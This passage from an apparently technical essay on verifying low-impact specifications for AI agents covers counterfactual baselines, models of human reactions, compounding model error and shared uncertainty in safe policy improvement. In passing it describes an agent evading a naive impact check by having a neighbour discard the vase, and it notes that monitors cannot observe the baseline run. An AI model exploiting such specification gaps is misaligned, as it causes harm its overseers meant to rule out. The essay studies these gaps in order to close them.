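where R⁺ is never below the true reachability and R⁻ is never above it. The result is never smaller than the true deviation, but it can be above 0 even when the two states are identical. The table shows this for a modeller who doesn't know whether the cupboard has a key.

| Situation | Assume there is a key | Use R⁺ and R⁻ | Check both candidate worlds and take the worse |
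|---|---|---|---|
| The robot locks the vase away; in the baseline it is on the shelf | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| The owner has locked the vase away in both runs | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

If there is no key, only the last column is right in both situations. R⁺ and R⁻ treat the key as present in one run and missing in the other, although both runs involve the same cupboard.

### Must people behave the same in both runs?

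Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose listing possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check that the specification holds for all of them. But if the specification compares two runs, we also need to decide whether people behave the same way in both, and what "the same" means.

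Suppose a vase stands in a narrow hallway, and its owner will knock it over if they walk to the front door. In the model, the owner can either walk to the door or stay seated. One robot sweeps another room, where the owner doesn't notice it, and another rings the doorbell. The baseline is to do nothing. The table gives each robot's largest deviation from the baseline. The deviation is 1 if the vase breaks in the robot's run or the baseline run but not both.

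| The owner's behaviour in the two runs | Robot sweeps | Robot rings the bell |
|---|---|---|
| May differ freely | 1 | 1 |
| Same actions | 0 | 0 |
| Same rule for reacting | 0 | 1 |

If the owner's behaviour may differ freely between runs, the sweeping robot fails, because the owner might walk to the door in its run and stay seated in the baseline. If the owner must take the same actions in both runs, the robot that rings the bell passes, even if the real owner would get up only because of the bell. Similarly, the AI that asked a neighbour to throw the vase away was not blamed.

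The third option avoids both errors. A rule specifies how the owner responds to what they see and hear, for example "walk to the door if the bell rings, otherwise stay seated". Under this rule, ringing the bell breaks a vase that would otherwise have survived. The sweeping robot has no effect under any rule, because the owner sees and hears the same things as in the baseline run.

Security researchers made the same change. *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, by O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, models users as strategies because older security conditions, designed for programs without interaction, can approve interactive programs that leak secrets. *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, by Clark and Hunt, shows that fixed inputs are enough if the program is deterministic. This shortcut doesn't help with low impact. Noninterference requires a protected user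 to see the same things in both runs, which gives the user no reason to react differently, but the owner of the vase hears the bell in only one run and may react to it.

A person who can notice 20 different things, and respond to each in one of two ways, could follow any of about a million rules for reacting. If the proof has to cover every conceivable rule, it has to cover an owner who smashes the vase on hearing any robot, so every audible robot fails. Someone therefore has to decide which reactions are plausible, and the proof doesn't cover a person whose real rule is left out.

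People's behavior also changes over time. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. To include this, the model's rule for how a driver behaves has to depend on what the driver has experienced over months. The extra aggression then counts as an impact of the cars, because it doesn't occur in a baseline without them.

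### How errors in the probabilities add up

The probabilities in a model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps. A policy that provably satisfies a specification in the model then satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. (They write ε instead of δ, but here ε is the tolerance.)

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a corresponding bound for the probability of any event within n steps. Imagine the model and the world running side by side, matched so that at each step they stay together with probability at least 1 − δ. After n steps, they are still together with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. An event can occur in one and not the other only if they have separated, so its two probabilities differ by at most

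E = 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ nδ.

Bian and Abate show that no smaller bound holds in general. They also warn that under a similar-looking definition of a small error per step, used in earlier work, the probability of reaching a state can be off by almost 1 after two steps, however small δ is.

A low-impact requirement compares two probabilities, and each can be off by up to E, so their difference can be off by up to 2E. With δ = 0.001 and n = 100, E is about 0.095 and 2E is about 0.19. For example, the vase might break with probability 0.5 under both policies in the model, while the true probabilities are 0.595 for the agent and 0.405 for the baseline. A proof that the deviation is 0 in the model therefore doesn't show that the true deviation is within a tolerance of 0.05.

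To keep 2E below 0.05, we would have to stop after 25 steps or reduce δ to about 0.00025. Even then, the error would leave almost no room within the tolerance for deviation in the model.

Such errors are hard to notice. Bian and Abate show that someone who sees a single run and guesses whether it came from the model or the world is right with probability at most 1/2 + E/2, which is about 55% here.

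Without a deadline, there may be no useful bound on the error in the model's probabilities. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) notes that two systems that are close at every step can differ greatly in their probability of ever reaching a state. If a vase never breaks in the model but breaks with probability 0.001 per step in the world, the error in the probability that it has broken is about 0.63 after 1,000 steps and approaches 1 as the steps continue.

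### Can a model be accurate enough?

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that world models will be accurate enough even for simpler requirements. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that sufficiently accurate models and data are very hard to obtain, and is extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

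Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to this kind of objection. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. Second, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

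The third reply is convincing, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. The second helps less with comparisons, because a system could plan well without predicting in detail how the world would have gone without it. Whether the first reply works for a comparison depends on how the model includes its uncertainty. The errors add up as above if each run has its own uncertainty, but some of the error may cancel if both runs share it.

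### When shared errors cancel

In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) study the closely related problem of guaranteeing that a new policy earns at least as much reward as a baseline when the model is inaccurate. The standard test compares the new policy's worst possible result with the baseline's best possible result. They point out that these results may come from two different worlds, so even the baseline can fail when compared with itself. They instead calculate the difference between the two policies in each candidate world and take the worst case.

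We can do the same for breakage. Suppose the gust in our running example comes from the left with probability w, and we know only that w is between 0.4 and 0.6. The vase breaks with probability w if the robot does nothing, w + 0.1(1 − w) if it dusts, and 1 − w if it moves the vase to the right shelf.

| Robot's action | Difference from doing nothing if w = 0.5 | Range if w is the same in both runs | Range if we bound each probability separately |
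|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Dust | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 | −0.14 to 0.24 |
| Move the vase | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The error cancels completely if the agent does nothing and almost completely if it dusts. It doesn't cancel if the agent moves the vase, because a higher w makes breakage more likely in the baseline and less likely in the agent's run.

More generally, let D(g) be the difference in the probability of breakage under circumstances g that the agent cannot influence, such as the direction of the gust. If the model gets D(g) right for every g, and the probability it gives to any set of circumstances is off by at most E, the overall difference is off by at most

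E · (max D − min D).

For dusting, D is 0 for a gust from the left and 0.1 for one from the right, so an E of 0.1 causes an error of at most 0.01. For moving the vase, D is −1 or 1, so the same E can cause an error of 0.2. This is another reason to check the requirement separately for each set of circumstances g. If |D(g)| ≤ ε for every g, the requirement holds however likely each g is.

This approach takes more computation. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the worst candidate world is NP-hard even for one given policy, because the same world has to apply to both runs. If the baseline's transition probabilities are known exactly, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. They consider treating these probabilities as known a reasonable approximation in practice, because the available data often come from running the baseline. The policy with the best guarantee may also have to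 randomise. In one of their examples, choosing between two actions by coin toss guarantees an improvement of 1/2, while no deterministic policy guarantees any.

Two later papers also let the baseline vary with the unknown world. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) measures machine controllers against an ideal controller that has information about the future. Recalculating the ideal controller for each possible version of the machine gave more accurate guarantees than designing it for one standard version. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), the best cautious policy keeps the baseline decision wherever the data don't show whether a change would help or harm. If the baseline is inaction, this policy acts only where the sign of the effect is clear.

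An error in the world model may not cancel even if it concerns a fact that is the same with and without the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Those facts are the same in both worlds, but they matter only if the robot releases the molecule. Similarly, errors about how often a dusting robot drops a vase, or how people respond to a doorbell, affect only the agent's run, and data from before the robot arrived do little to correct them.

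Once the robot starts work, the baseline is harder to check than the run with the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues want people or software to be able to monitor the relevant parts of the world model while the system runs. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens with the robot there, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If the weather changes, the model can still be corrected for both runs, because the robot doesn't affect the weather. But if the owner's habits change, monitoring alone can't show whether they would have changed anyway.
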